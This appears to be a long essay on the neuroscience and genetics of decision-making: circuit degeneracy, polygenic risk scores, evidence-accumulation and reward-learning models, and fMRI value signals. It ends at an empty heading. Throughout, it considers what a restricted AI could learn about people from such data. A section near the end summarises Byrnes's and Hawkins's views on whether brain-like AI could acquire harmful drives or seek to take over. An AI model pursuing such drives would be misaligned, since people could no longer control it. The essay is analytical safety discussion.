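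Circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions can also respond differently to stress. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) built 750 model neurons with random amounts of seven channel types and joined them in pairs, so that each cell inhibited the other. A pair counted as working if its cells took turns firing, almost exactly half a cycle apart, with a period between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Of 281,625 possible pairs, 137,028 could do this with suitable synapses. They then studied 7,690 working circuits, blocking or boosting one channel type at a time in small steps. Some circuits kept their timing and others lost it, although all had begun with similar output. The pyloric circuits of living crabs similarly "crash" in different ways at extreme temperatures.

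A single neuron can produce this effect. Intense activity and seizures raise the potassium concentration outside neurons. By the Nernst equation, with 140 millimolar inside, a rise from 5 to 12.5 outside moves potassium's equilibrium potential from −89 to about −65 millivolts, much closer to the voltage at which a neuron fires. Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, simulated one neuron 10,000 times with different sodium, potassium and chloride conductances and different amounts of potassium outside. At low potassium, two of their example neurons responded almost identically to a pulse of current, and a third responded differently. At 12.5 millimolar all three fired bursts without any stimulation, but the two similar neurons now started and stopped their bursts differently, and one of them resembled the third. Cafaro and colleagues suggest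 that such hidden differences could help explain why people with epilepsy respond differently to the same treatment, though a model of one cell can't establish that.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) compares how synapses and channels affect the rhythm of the pyloric circuit. The researchers created 100 models of the circuit with widely different settings but similar rhythms. Each model had 27 intrinsic conductances, which belong to the neurons themselves, and seven synaptic ones. They multiplied either the intrinsic or the synaptic set by random factors, up to a change of 100 per cent, and simulated 1,000 variations at every size of change. In all 100 models, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons, although many accounts of learning assume that a circuit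 changes mainly through its synapses.

Altering 27 numbers at random would be expected to do more damage than altering seven, but Fournier and colleagues also varied conductances two at a time, which makes the comparison fairer. In one model, the rhythm survived across 49 to 58 per cent of the tested range for the main sodium and potassium conductances, depending on the neuron, and across 62 to 94 per cent for pairs of synapses. The rhythm was still more sensitive to the sodium and potassium conductances than to the synapses, though these two are the largest conductances in each cell and so are probably among the most disruptive to change. Generalising from a stomach rhythm to a brain that learns is a much bigger step, but the result suggests that a map of connections leaves out much of what a circuit does, which is a problem for anyone hoping to simulate a whole brain from its wiring.

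Degeneracy makes channel data harder to learn from, but probably less than it seems. Gonçalves and colleagues used simulations to find the whole range of settings compatible with a recorded pyloric rhythm, so a learner with a good simulator can work out which differences matter. But mastering this would teach a system only about the crab's stomach, not about which foods the crab prefers.

### From genes to risk-taking

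DNA contains the instructions for building channels and receptors, so a possible shortcut past this complexity is to compare people with different versions of a gene and see whether they choose differently.

Kuhnen and Chiao (2009), in *Genetic Determinants of Financial Risk Taking*, tried this with 65 people and two genes. One was DRD4, the gene for the dopamine D4 receptor. The other, which comes in a long and a short version, encodes the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin from the synapse. On each of 96 trials, participants divided $23 or $28 between a safe investment and a risky one with two equally likely returns. One trial, drawn at random at the end, determined their pay, so every choice could count. The researchers then calculated how much more or less each person risked than expected from the terms on offer.

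The 21 people with two short copies of the serotonin transporter gene put $2.69 less into the risky investment than everyone else, or about 28 per cent of the average amount. The 15 people with the seven-repeat version of DRD4 put in $2.46 more, or about 25 per cent. If these differences were real and held generally, knowing a person's versions of these two genes would be useful for predicting how they invest.

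There were good reasons for doubt even then. Kuhnen and Chiao used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they had predicted the directions in advance, but an ordinary two-tailed test would have roughly doubled the p-value of the DRD4 result, taking it past the usual 5 per cent limit. The groups were also tiny. Candidate-gene studies like this one, which test a few plausible genes, have a poor record. Zambrano cites a review of 103 psychiatric studies of how particular genes interact with the environment, in which 96 per cent of new findings were positive but only 27 per cent of replication attempts were. Analyses that pooled many studies also found no robust link between the DRD4 repeats and novelty seeking.

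Genome-wide association studies don't require researchers to guess in advance which genes matter. They test millions of common single-letter differences in DNA, one at a time, and use a very strict threshold (a probability below 5 in 100 million) because so many tests would otherwise produce many false positives. Clifton, Perry and colleagues (2018), in *Genome–wide association study for risk taking propensity indicates shared pathways*, found 26 regions of the genome associated with risk-taking among 436,236 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The variant with the largest effect multiplied the odds of calling oneself a risk-taker by 1.049 per copy. Since 26.1 per cent of participants called themselves risk-takers, one extra copy would raise an average person's chance of doing so to about 27 per cent.

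Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019), in *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors*, combined data from UK Biobank and customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. Their analyses covered more than a million people, including 939,908 in the main search for variants linked to general risk tolerance. That search found 124 variants in 99 regions, and no variant explained as much as 0.02 per cent of the variation between people. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 40,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a variant that explained the full 0.02 per cent, at the lenient 5 per cent threshold. A study of 65 people had almost no chance of finding effects this small. The new associations held up fairly well in a further 35,445 people, where 94 of the 123 variants that could be checked had an effect in the same direction.

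Karlsson Linnér and colleagues reviewed 132 earlier articles, which had concentrated on cortisol, dopamine, serotonin, oestrogen and testosterone. Genes connected with these five systems were no more strongly associated with risk tolerance than other genes. The researchers also found no meaningful association for the 15 most frequently tested genes, which included both genes from Kuhnen and Chiao's 2009 study. The two variants in that study are differences in length, which a genome-wide study picks up only through single-letter differences nearby, but the data covered most of the variants that earlier researchers had typically used. The results pointed instead to glutamate and GABA, the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, but nearly every circuit in the brain uses both, so this finding narrows down the mechanism very little.

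### How much a score can predict

A polygenic score combines the tiny effects of many genetic variants. It multiplies the number of copies a person has of each variant by that variant's estimated effect and sums the results, often over a million variants or more. The 2019 score explained 1.6 per cent of the variation in risk tolerance, 0.6 per cent in driving over the speed limit and about 0.15 per cent in drinking and smoking. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, *Matthias Sutter is co-author of large-scale study published in Nature Genetics*, the researchers cautioned that the score cannot meaningfully predict a particular person's risk tolerance or behaviour.

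For a trait that varies smoothly, a predictor that explains a share R² of the variation removes about −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits of uncertainty, or roughly 0.012 bits when R² is 1.6 per cent. Knowing someone's sex removes more. In UK Biobank, 34 per cent of men and 19 per cent of women described themselves as risk-takers, so sex removes about 0.02 bits of uncertainty per answer.

Newer scores have not changed the picture much. Alemu, Terskaya and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository*, offer a risk-tolerance score based on 1,427,867 people, the same number as in the repository's first release, though with a better method of weighting the variants. They estimate how well a score should perform as

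R² = (h²)²/(h² + M/N)

where h² is the share of variation that the common variants could explain with perfect information, M is about 60,000 independent variants and N is the number of people. With the 2019 estimate of 4.5 per cent for h², the larger sample should give an R² of about 2.3 per cent. An infinite sample would give 4.5 per cent, or about 0.03 bits, close to the rough figure for brain scans of shoppers. Studies of twins put the total genetic contribution nearer 30 per cent. If geneticists could find all of that, perhaps in rarer variants, a score would remove about 0.26 bits, which would no longer be trivial.

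Recent tests in young people have produced a mixed but mostly weak set of results:

| Study | What the score predicted | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| *Genetic associations of risk behaviours and educational achievement* (2024) | Children's risk behaviours | 0.05% |
| *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (2025) | Impatience and impulsive urges | 0.36–0.44% |
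| *Externalizing as a common genetic influence* (2025) | Traits including adventurousness, impulsivity and depression | 1.05–3.25% |

The lowest figure came from a score that used only 303 variants, and the highest range was measured in-sample, which tends to overstate how well a score predicts. Genetic scores can predict some traits considerably better than they have so far predicted risk-taking. *Genetic associations of risk behaviours and educational achievement* found that a score for education explained 9.83 per cent of the variation in children's exam results.

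Describing oneself as a risk-taker may be a poor substitute for investing real money, which would be a defence of the 2009 study. The descriptions also change, since about 14 per cent of the people whom UK Biobank asked again gave a different answer at their first follow-up. But questions closer to actual choices have not revealed large effects either. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (2025) used answers from 134,935 people to a 27-item questionnaire on choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The answers yield an impatience parameter, k. The present value of a sum A after a delay D is usually modelled as A/(1 + kD), so at k = 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 now. The study found 11 regions of the genome associated with k, and all the common variants together accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in k.

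All these datasets can be used to link DNA to behaviour only because they pair it with people's answers to questions about their behaviour. In UK Biobank, the link to risk tolerance came from a single yes-or-no question. Without the answers, the same genomes would still be useful for studying ancestry or proteins, but no analysis of the DNA alone would show which variants go with risk-taking. Developers of a restricted AI could quite easily remove the answers from its training data, but they would also have to remove the published variant weights, because each weight summarises how thousands of people answered.

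Most of what neuroscientists know at this level is tissue knowledge, much of it about nonhuman tissue. The equations for channels and synapses contain no mental content. The rules for strengthening synapses come closer to a shared decision algorithm, because any animal that learns from experience needs some way to change its circuits, but predicting a choice also requires knowing which cells connect and what makes each one fire. A polygenic score is an individual model, though a very poor one, and the share of people who call themselves risk-takers is a human-typical parameter that came from the questionnaire.

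## Circuits that make decisions

Neuroscientists who study circuits can record from the cells involved while an animal decides. Two computations dominate this work. In one, the brain adds up evidence until it has enough to act on. In the other, it learns from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Mathematicians and psychologists had described versions of both before anyone found matching activity in a brain, and researchers now fit similar equations to data from flies, rats, monkeys and people.

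### Adding up evidence

The usual mathematical description of evidence accumulation is the drift-diffusion model. Take a monkey doing the moving-dots task, and suppose the correct answer is right. The model has a running total, x, which starts at zero and changes according to

dx = v dt + dW

The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence favours the correct answer, so it is higher when more of the dots move together. The term dW is random noise with a strength of 1, which means that noise alone would spread the total by about √t after a time t. The monkey answers "right" if x reaches an upper bound, +a, and "left" if it reaches −a first. A higher bound means a more cautious monkey. Two formulas follow:

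probability correct = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

With v at 0.5 and a at 1, the model is correct 73 per cent of the time and takes about 0.9 units of time to decide. Raising a to 2 lifts accuracy to 88 per cent but lengthens the average decision to 3.0 units. Doubling the drift, v, while keeping a at 1 gives the same 88 per cent in under 0.8 units. Accuracy and response times together can therefore show whether an animal is being careful or has an easy task, which accuracy alone can't, and this is a large part of the model's appeal.

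Caution takes time, so it can reduce the rate of reward. If the units are seconds and the only penalty for a mistake is the time spent on it, the lower bound yields more rewards per minute unless the pause between trials is longer than about nine and a half seconds. The bound that researchers measure may therefore depend on the experiment as well as the animal.

The model can also handle expectations. If the dots drift right on 80 per cent of trials, x can start above zero. The starting point that weights this expectation correctly is ln(0.8/0.2)/(2v), or about 1.39 when v is 0.5. With the bounds at ±2, overall accuracy stays at 88 per cent but the mean decision time falls from 3.0 to 1.4. However, the model is right on 98 per cent of the trials in which the dots drift right and only 47 per cent of those in which they drift left.

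The best-known evidence that brains do something like this comes from monkeys. In 2002 Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, towards the back of the cortex, while monkeys watched moving dots and indicated the direction of motion with an eye movement. When a monkey was about to choose the direction a neuron favoured, the neuron's firing rate climbed, and it climbed more steeply when the motion was clearer. Just before the eyes moved, the rate reached about the same level however clear the motion had been, as if it had hit a bound. But in 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues reported that silencing this area with a drug hardly changed monkeys' choices. Either the area reflects a decision made elsewhere, or other areas can produce the decision without it.

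Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, searched for accumulation across most of the mouse brain. Fifteen mice watched a drifting striped pattern whose speed changed at random every 50 milliseconds, and had to lick a spout when they noticed a lasting increase. Any lick or movement before the increase ended the trial. Without this rule, activity related to licking, which involves at least half of the neurons in the recorded regions, would hide the much sparser response to the pattern.

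A mouse could do this task without adding anything up, by waiting for one unusually fast moment. Khilkevich and colleagues checked for this by looking at false alarms. Two fast moments within a quarter of a second of each other set off a premature lick more often than two independent chances would. The behaviour fitted a leaky accumulator, which follows

dx/dt = −x/τ + input

with τ at about 0.25 seconds. A brief burst of evidence still counts for 37 per cent of its original weight after a quarter of a second, but for only 2 per cent after a full second. The basic drift-diffusion model, by contrast, forgets nothing. Forgetting is sensible here, because the mouse is waiting for a change and old evidence says little about whether it has just happened.

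The team recorded 15,406 units, each probably a single neuron, in 51 regions. Early visual areas responded briefly to each fast moment. In the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and parts of the midbrain and thalamus, the response outlasted the moment by several hundred milliseconds, long enough for the response to a second fast moment to add to it. This pattern emerged only after training, and how long a region retained evidence did not depend on how slowly its activity generally changed. If so many regions accumulate evidence in parallel, it is less surprising that monkeys cope without one of them.

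Researchers who look for accumulation may be inclined to find it. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* offers some reassurance, because its method starts from behaviour alone and finds the simplest machine, with only a few internal states, that reproduces an animal's choices. Some of these machines matched accumulators that psychologists had already proposed, including one in which the totals for rival options leak away and suppress each other.

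### Learning from surprise

An accumulator explains how an animal reaches one decision, but not how it learns which decisions pay. The simplest account of that uses a reward prediction error, δ, which is the reward received, r, minus the reward expected, V. The animal then shifts its expectation by some fraction of the error:

δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a mouse has never had water from a particular spout, so V is 0, and that each drop is worth 1. With α at 0.2, the first two drops have these effects:

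1. δ = 1 − 0 = 1, so V rises to 0.2.
2. δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so V rises to 0.36.

After ten drops, V is about 0.89, and the mouse learns very little from another drop. If the spout then runs dry, the error is −0.89 and V falls to about 0.71.

Another equation turns expectations into choices, commonly by setting the probability of choosing A over B to 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where β measures how closely the animal follows its expectations. If V_A is 0.36 and V_B is 0, the animal picks A about 75 per cent of the time when β is 3 and 97 per cent of the time when β is 10.

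Rewards often arrive some time after the event that predicts them, so a fuller version of the rule, called temporal-difference learning, also counts changes in expectation as errors. Ignoring any discount for delay, the error at each moment is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and juice worth 1 always follows. Before the light, the animal's expectation is 0. The light raises it to 1, which produces an error of 1 before any juice has arrived. When the juice comes, the animal receives what it expected, so the error is 0. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1.

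Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys fired a burst when juice arrived without warning. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired the burst at the signal instead. When the experimenters withheld the juice, the neurons fired below their usual rate at about the time it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the neurons were broadcasting the error in temporal-difference learning.

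Those recordings showed only a correlation, but later experiments suggested that dopamine neurons help cause learning. A rat that already expects sugar after one cue normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the sugar is not surprising. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2013 that rats did learn about the second cue if the researchers used light to activate their dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived, apparently because the activation affected learning as a surprising reward would.

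Later studies have challenged this reading of dopamine. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times, with no cue, and found that the dopamine response grew. On the standard account, it should have stayed the same or shrunk as the mice came to expect some sugar in that setting. Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from an important event to work out what caused it. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues argued that, in mice learning a task from scratch, dopamine behaved more like the learning rate α than the error δ.

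Defenders of the prediction-error account say it can explain many of these results if the theorist describes the animal's situation properly. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues showed that a temporal-difference model could explain both licking and dopamine in mice when extra rewards made a cue less informative, as long as the model also learned what to expect between cues. They found that Jeong's alternative did worse. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers rarely know in advance how an animal divides up its situation. The dispute matters less for predicting choices than for understanding dopamine, because an animal can learn from surprises whether or not dopamine signals them.

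### Choices, rewards and expectations across the mouse brain

The wheel-turning experiment by Meshulam and colleagues covered enough of the mouse brain to show how much of it takes part in such computations. Their prediction method could not separate the direction of the turn from the side on which the pattern appeared, so they also compared trials that differed in only one of the two. On this stricter test, about 4 per cent of neurons fired differently before left and right turns, while 0.5 per cent fired differently depending on the side of the pattern. The second figure may be low partly because many of the visual neurons they sampled respond to other parts of the screen.

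Signals about the pattern appeared in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and in the primary visual cortex after about 42. They took 100 to 120 milliseconds to appear in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up gradually, as it would in an accumulator.

Movement and reward had much wider effects. The researchers could estimate the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 regions in their main analysis, and could tell from nearly every region whether the mouse had just been right or wrong. The second result could reflect a reward signal reaching the whole brain, or it could reflect licking, because mice lick when they get water. A rhythm of about ten cycles a second appeared in many regions on rewarded trials only, and it closely followed the licking. Meshulam and colleagues could not separate reward from licking with these data. To do so, they suggest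 stimulating dopamine neurons directly, with no water to drink, or giving water to a mouse that is no longer thirsty.

The same recordings also contain traces of what the mice expected. The mice got no signal when the favoured side switched, so they could only estimate the current odds from recent trials. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, calculated the best possible estimate at each point in a session. On trials with nothing on the screen, a mouse that knew the favoured side and always chose it would be right 80 per cent of the time. An observer who made the best possible estimate, and chose each side in proportion to its estimated probability, would be right 61.1 per cent of the time. The mice came close, at 58.7 per cent. They adjusted about half as fast after a switch, with a time constant of five trials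 compared with 2.4 for the observer.

The mice's expectations hardly mattered when the pattern was easy to see, which suggests that they were weighing expectation against evidence rather than turning one way out of habit. An accumulator that starts nearer one bound behaves the same way, because strong evidence soon outweighs the starting bias.

Findling and colleagues then tried to decode the estimate from brain activity in roughly the half-second before each pattern appeared, while the mouse held the wheel still. Both the estimate and the recordings drift slowly, and two slow signals can correlate by chance. The team therefore generated fake sessions by the same random process and tested whether the real sequence of trials fitted the recordings better than the fake ones did. It did in 73 of 242 regions (about 30 per cent), compared with the roughly 12 expected by chance at the threshold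 they used. When they added a second recording method and corrected for the number of regions tested, 58 regions (24 per cent) remained. These included the visual thalamus and primary visual cortex, which many theories treat as only passing evidence to decision-making areas.

It is easy to overstate what such recordings can predict. In *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings from 25 mice doing the same task and predicted their left and right turns with 79.6 per cent accuracy. By the measure used earlier, that removes about 0.27 bits of uncertainty per choice. But they left out trials with a blank screen, and on the rest a mouse nearly always has a visual cue to guide its choice. Mice in the larger experiment were right on about 81 per cent of all trials, so predicting the correct turn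 from the screen alone would probably have been at least as accurate as using the network.

### How much carries over to people

There is a reasonable case that much of this applies to humans. Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, argue that abilities such as planning and reasoning consist of simpler operations, some of which humans share even with insects. *Beyond the Lab* is more skeptical. It recognizes the value of animal research but considers animals "at best" partial analogues of human cognition, because species differ in their evolutionary history, their brains and the pressures they live under.

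Each side could be right about a different part of the drift-diffusion model. The model's form is the rule that noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, and its parameters are v, a and the starting point. The form, learned from monkeys, is enough to predict that people will also do worse when fewer dots move together. Predicting how much worse requires human data, and the answer would change with the instructions and the pay.

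But a model with a wrong parameter can still predict choices fairly well. Suppose people behave as if v is 0.5 and a is 2, while a system trained on animals uses an a of 1. Given the direction of the dots, the system predicts that people will be right 73 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 88. Its predictions remove about 0.38 bits of uncertainty per choice, compared with 0.47 for a system with the correct value of a. Most of this reduction comes from predicting that people will be right more often than not, which hardly requires neuroscience. The system would predict decision times much less well, underestimating them by a factor of three.

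Researchers have fitted the same kinds of reward-learning model to several species, as Ji-An and colleagues did with their tiny networks. Such a network can imitate many different learning rules, so its success across species is only weak evidence that the species share one. What it learned from each subject is more informative. One monkey moved towards indifference after an unrewarded choice, as the simple prediction-error rule implies, whereas a fully rational observer of that task would have taken the failure as evidence for the other option. In a larger network fitted to the same monkey, the value of the chosen option drifted towards that of the alternative after a failure, an effect that neither theory includes.

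Modeling the human data required networks of 5 to 20 units, larger than those needed for the animal data. Some of this difference probably comes from the tasks, since people chose among up to six actions in total and the animals chose between two.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) sought more readable models. They adapted FunSearch, a tool that has a language model repeatedly rewrite short computer programs and keeps those that score well. Each program was a candidate learning rule with adjustable numbers, which they fitted to each subject separately. For each of the three species in the data, the best programs predicted choices better than the best existing models.

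This design separates a model's form from its parameters, and a follow-up took it further. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, developed programs on half of the subjects in each dataset and tested them on the other half, refitting only the parameters. They searched first for the most accurate programs and then for simpler ones that people could understand. Their score is the typical probability that a program assigned to the choice a subject made. The table shows how far the most accurate programs improved on a strong hand-built model.

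| Task | Gain, in percentage points | What stood out in the programs |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing among four keys | 5.8 | The latest reward replaces the old value |
| Monkeys choosing among three images | 0.47 | Novelty has its own running score, separate from reward |
| Rats choosing between two ports | 0.50 | Several learning processes influence one another |
| Flies choosing between two odours | 0.51 | The speed of learning changes with experience |
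| Rats whose choices lead to reward through an uncertain middle step | 1.4 | Each option has its own value, which fades |

The gain was by far the largest for people, so their hand-built model had missed more behaviour than the animals' models had. That model used the ordinary prediction-error rule. Suppose a key has been worth 80 points and now gives 40. With a learning rate of 0.2, the ordinary rule lowers its value to 72. The discovered programs set it straight to 40, as if people just remember the last result. The values of unpressed keys drift towards the recent average reward. Together these rules make the odd prediction that a good result on the last trial should encourage people to press the same key again, but good results before that should encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data. They also confirmed a second prediction, that after a long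 run of presses on one key had been broken, people were less likely to return to that key the longer the run had been. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* also gives memory a large part in human choices.

This evidence suggests that finding even the form of the model may require human data, but the contrast between species is less sharp than it looks. The ordinary rule also replaces the old value with the new one when α equals 1, so part of the human program could count as a shared rule with an extreme setting. The tasks were also very different, because people saw a score between 1 and 100, which is easy to remember, while the rats and flies either got a reward or didn't. A fairer test would give several species tasks that are as similar as possible. It would then refit the numbers in a program found for rats to people's data and measure how much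 worse it does than a program found for people.

The language models that wrote the programs were trained on human text, and they used terms from the psychology literature as variable names. Neither team therefore shows that a system with no prior knowledge of people could find these rules.

The learning rule also takes the reward, r, as given, a limitation that refitting α or β can't fix. For a thirsty mouse, r is a drop of water, which the experimenter can control fairly well. For a person, r might be money, praise, or winning an argument, and the equation doesn't determine which of these matters or how much.

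### Learning algorithms and innate drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks neuroscientists pay far too little attention to where r comes from. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) divides the brain by what its parts do, instead of by scale. On this view, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem do other things, including calculating rewards. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* calls the two groups the learning and steering subsystems. Byrnes suggests, as a simplified example, that a human brainstem might reward a person for gaining social status while a squirrel's rewards it for burying nuts, in which case similar learning algorithms would produce very different animals.

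The mouse recordings don't fit this division neatly. Findling and colleagues found the learned expectation in parts of the brainstem as well as in the cortex, and Meshulam and colleagues found some of the strongest choice signals in the brainstem. A region can receive the results of learning without doing any itself, so these findings don't refute the division, but they do show that a learned signal in a region isn't enough to tell which subsystem the region belongs to.

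Byrnes worries that if researchers work out the cortex before human social drives, people will be able to build very capable learners without knowing how to give them anything like compassion. Byrnes would much prefer researchers to understand social drives long before the brain's learning algorithms. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* rates research programmes out of five stars, giving five to working out human social instincts and "negative 5 stars" to unravelling the learning algorithms. Discovering those algorithms would not require anything close to a full understanding of the brain. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* compares it to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which takes far less knowledge than explaining everything a trained network does and the physics of the chip it runs on.

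On this view, some circuit research is riskier than the rest. Byrnes welcomes complete wiring maps, because a map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned and only indirectly how it learned it. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem should reveal hundreds of specialised circuits that few researchers have tried to trace.

*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, accepts this division and agrees that work on the steering subsystem could help make AI safe. Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur who also divides the brain roughly this way, is much less worried. He has argued that a machine modelled on the cortex would lack the drives of the older parts of the brain, and so would not want to survive or take over. The learning rule suggests a problem with this argument. If r is always zero, every V stays at zero and the machine chooses at random. Anyone who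 wants it to do useful work has to supply some r, and Byrnes warns that they could supply a bad one.

A better reply to Byrnes is that capable learning systems have mostly come from outside neuroscience. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988, nine years before Schultz, Dayan and Montague used it to explain dopamine. Anyone who wanted to build a machine with the algorithm already could, and neuroscientists mainly learned from the recordings that brains might use it too. The strongest AI systems of 2026 came from training large networks on text and on tasks with checkable answers, without a detailed understanding of the cortex. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, an expectation that has become much harder to defend. If they do not level off, holding back research on the cortex would do little to delay transformative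 AI.

The reply is weaker if brains use a learning method that machines still lack. Children learn to talk from perhaps a hundred million words or fewer, while language models train on trillions. Finding a circuit that explains the difference might make powerful AI far cheaper to build, and the concern would then apply in full.

A restricted AI that studied only how mice accumulate evidence and learn from water rewards would learn little about what people want, which is the purpose of the restriction. But it would be working on the learning algorithms that Byrnes most wants to delay, and it could not study the human social drives that Byrnes wants understood first.

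## Human cognitive neuroscience

The usual way to find out what people want is to ask them or watch them choose. A human brain-imaging experiment therefore needs a task, a record of what each person did, and a brain signal that researchers can relate to both. The behavioural record provides data about human decisions even without the scan.

### What the scanner measures

Functional MRI works because deoxygenated blood slightly distorts the scanner's magnetic field, so the image brightens where fresh blood has displaced it. The brightening is small and peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it. Each point in the image covers a cube of brain two or three millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Functional MRI therefore misses most of what a probe in a mouse's brain would record, including the order in which cells fire.

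For each point, researchers typically fit an equation of the form

y(t) = β₀ + β(x ∗ h)(t) + noise

Here y is the brightness over time, β₀ is its baseline, and x is a quantity that varied during the task, such as the price on a screen. The symbol ∗ means that each event in x spreads out over time in the shape of h, the slow response of the blood. If β is large compared with the noise, the brightness at that point follows x.

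### Signals of subjective value

Sometimes x cannot be observed directly. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher scanned people who were choosing between $20 now and a larger sum later. They estimated each person's impatience parameter k from their choices, then used it to calculate what each delayed offer was worth to that person. Someone with a k of 0.01 per day values $40 in 30 days at about $31 and should wait for it, while someone with a k of 0.1 values it at $10 and should take the $20. These values correlated with activity in the ventral striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens), the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex.

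Experiments with other goods have found similar signals. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues had 19 hungry people bid for snacks, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, rose with the amount they were willing to pay. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Kable pooled 206 imaging studies and found that the ventral striatum and the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded to value fairly consistently, whether the reward was money or something else. This supports the idea that the brain compares different goods on a common scale. However, the striatum also responds to reward prediction errors, so increased activity there could mean that something is valuable or just that it is better than expected.

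Kable and Glimcher's scans showed where the brain tracks a quantity that the researchers had already worked out from behaviour. A researcher who knew a person's discount rate, k, could predict that person's choices without a scanner. Predicting them from scans alone would first require a record of choices to learn how the strength of the scan signal relates to what people choose.

### Reasoning about other people's minds

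Researchers have used both brain imaging and brain stimulation to study how people reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher compared brain activity while people read stories about a person with an outdated belief and stories about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of something that no longer matches the world, but only the first involves a mind. The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, was much more active for the stories about beliefs. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues disrupted this region with magnetic pulses in two small experiments. Participants judged failed attempts to harm someone as more acceptable when the region was disrupted, as if they were giving less weight to intent.

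This evidence shows where in the brain this kind of reasoning occurs, but the strength of the signal is a poor measure of how well someone does it. In 2013, Nicholas Dufour and colleagues compared 462 non-autistic adults with 31 autistic adults and found no difference in how these regions responded to stories about false beliefs, even though autistic people often find social reasoning harder in daily life.

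Researchers can use games to measure how many steps ahead people reason. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects others to choose at random will expect an average of 50 and pick 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way will pick 22, and one who reasons a step further will pick 15. Giorgio Coricelli and Rosemarie Nagel scanned 20 people playing versions of this game. They used the numbers people picked to identify who had thought further ahead, and found more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex of those players.

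Very little of the mental content studied in these experiments comes from the images. In the story task, for example, the researchers wrote down what the character believed.

### Forecasting people and crowds

In the shopping experiment by Knutson and colleagues, brain activity predicted purchases only modestly better than chance, and it added almost nothing to predictions based on what people said about the products. Studies that forecast the behavior of large groups have produced more surprising results. In 2012 Gregory Berns and Sara Moore reported that nucleus accumbens activity in 27 teenagers listening to unfamiliar songs was related to how well the songs sold over the next three years, although the teenagers' own ratings were not.

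Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson found something similar in 2017 with crowdfunding, in which members of the public pledge money to projects online. Thirty people in a scanner decided whether to fund 36 proposed films. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted their own decisions, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would reach their funding targets weeks later. The participants' decisions did not. One explanation is that a decision combines an early emotional reaction, which many people share, with personal considerations that don't carry over to strangers. If so, a measure of the early reaction could predict the crowd's choices better than the decision does.

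Having only 36 projects limits how precisely the study can measure this. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 22 right about 12 per cent of the time. But Genevsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study. Results for share prices have been more mixed. In 2021 Mirre Stallen, Nicholas Borg and Knutson reported that nucleus accumbens activity in 34 people forecast whether a share would rise or fall, while anterior insula activity forecast reversals in its direction. When they repeated the experiment with 39 new people and different shares, only the insula result replicated.

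All these studies compare the scans with the opinions or choices of a few dozen people. This is a fair way to test whether the brain signal contains extra information, but a weak test of whether anyone needs it. A video platform can show a clip to 10,000 users and count how many keep watching, which gives it a much larger sample of the behaviour it wants to predict. The scans probably contain a little information about crowds that small groups can't report, but most of what a learner could use to predict people is in records of what they did.

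### How many people a study needs

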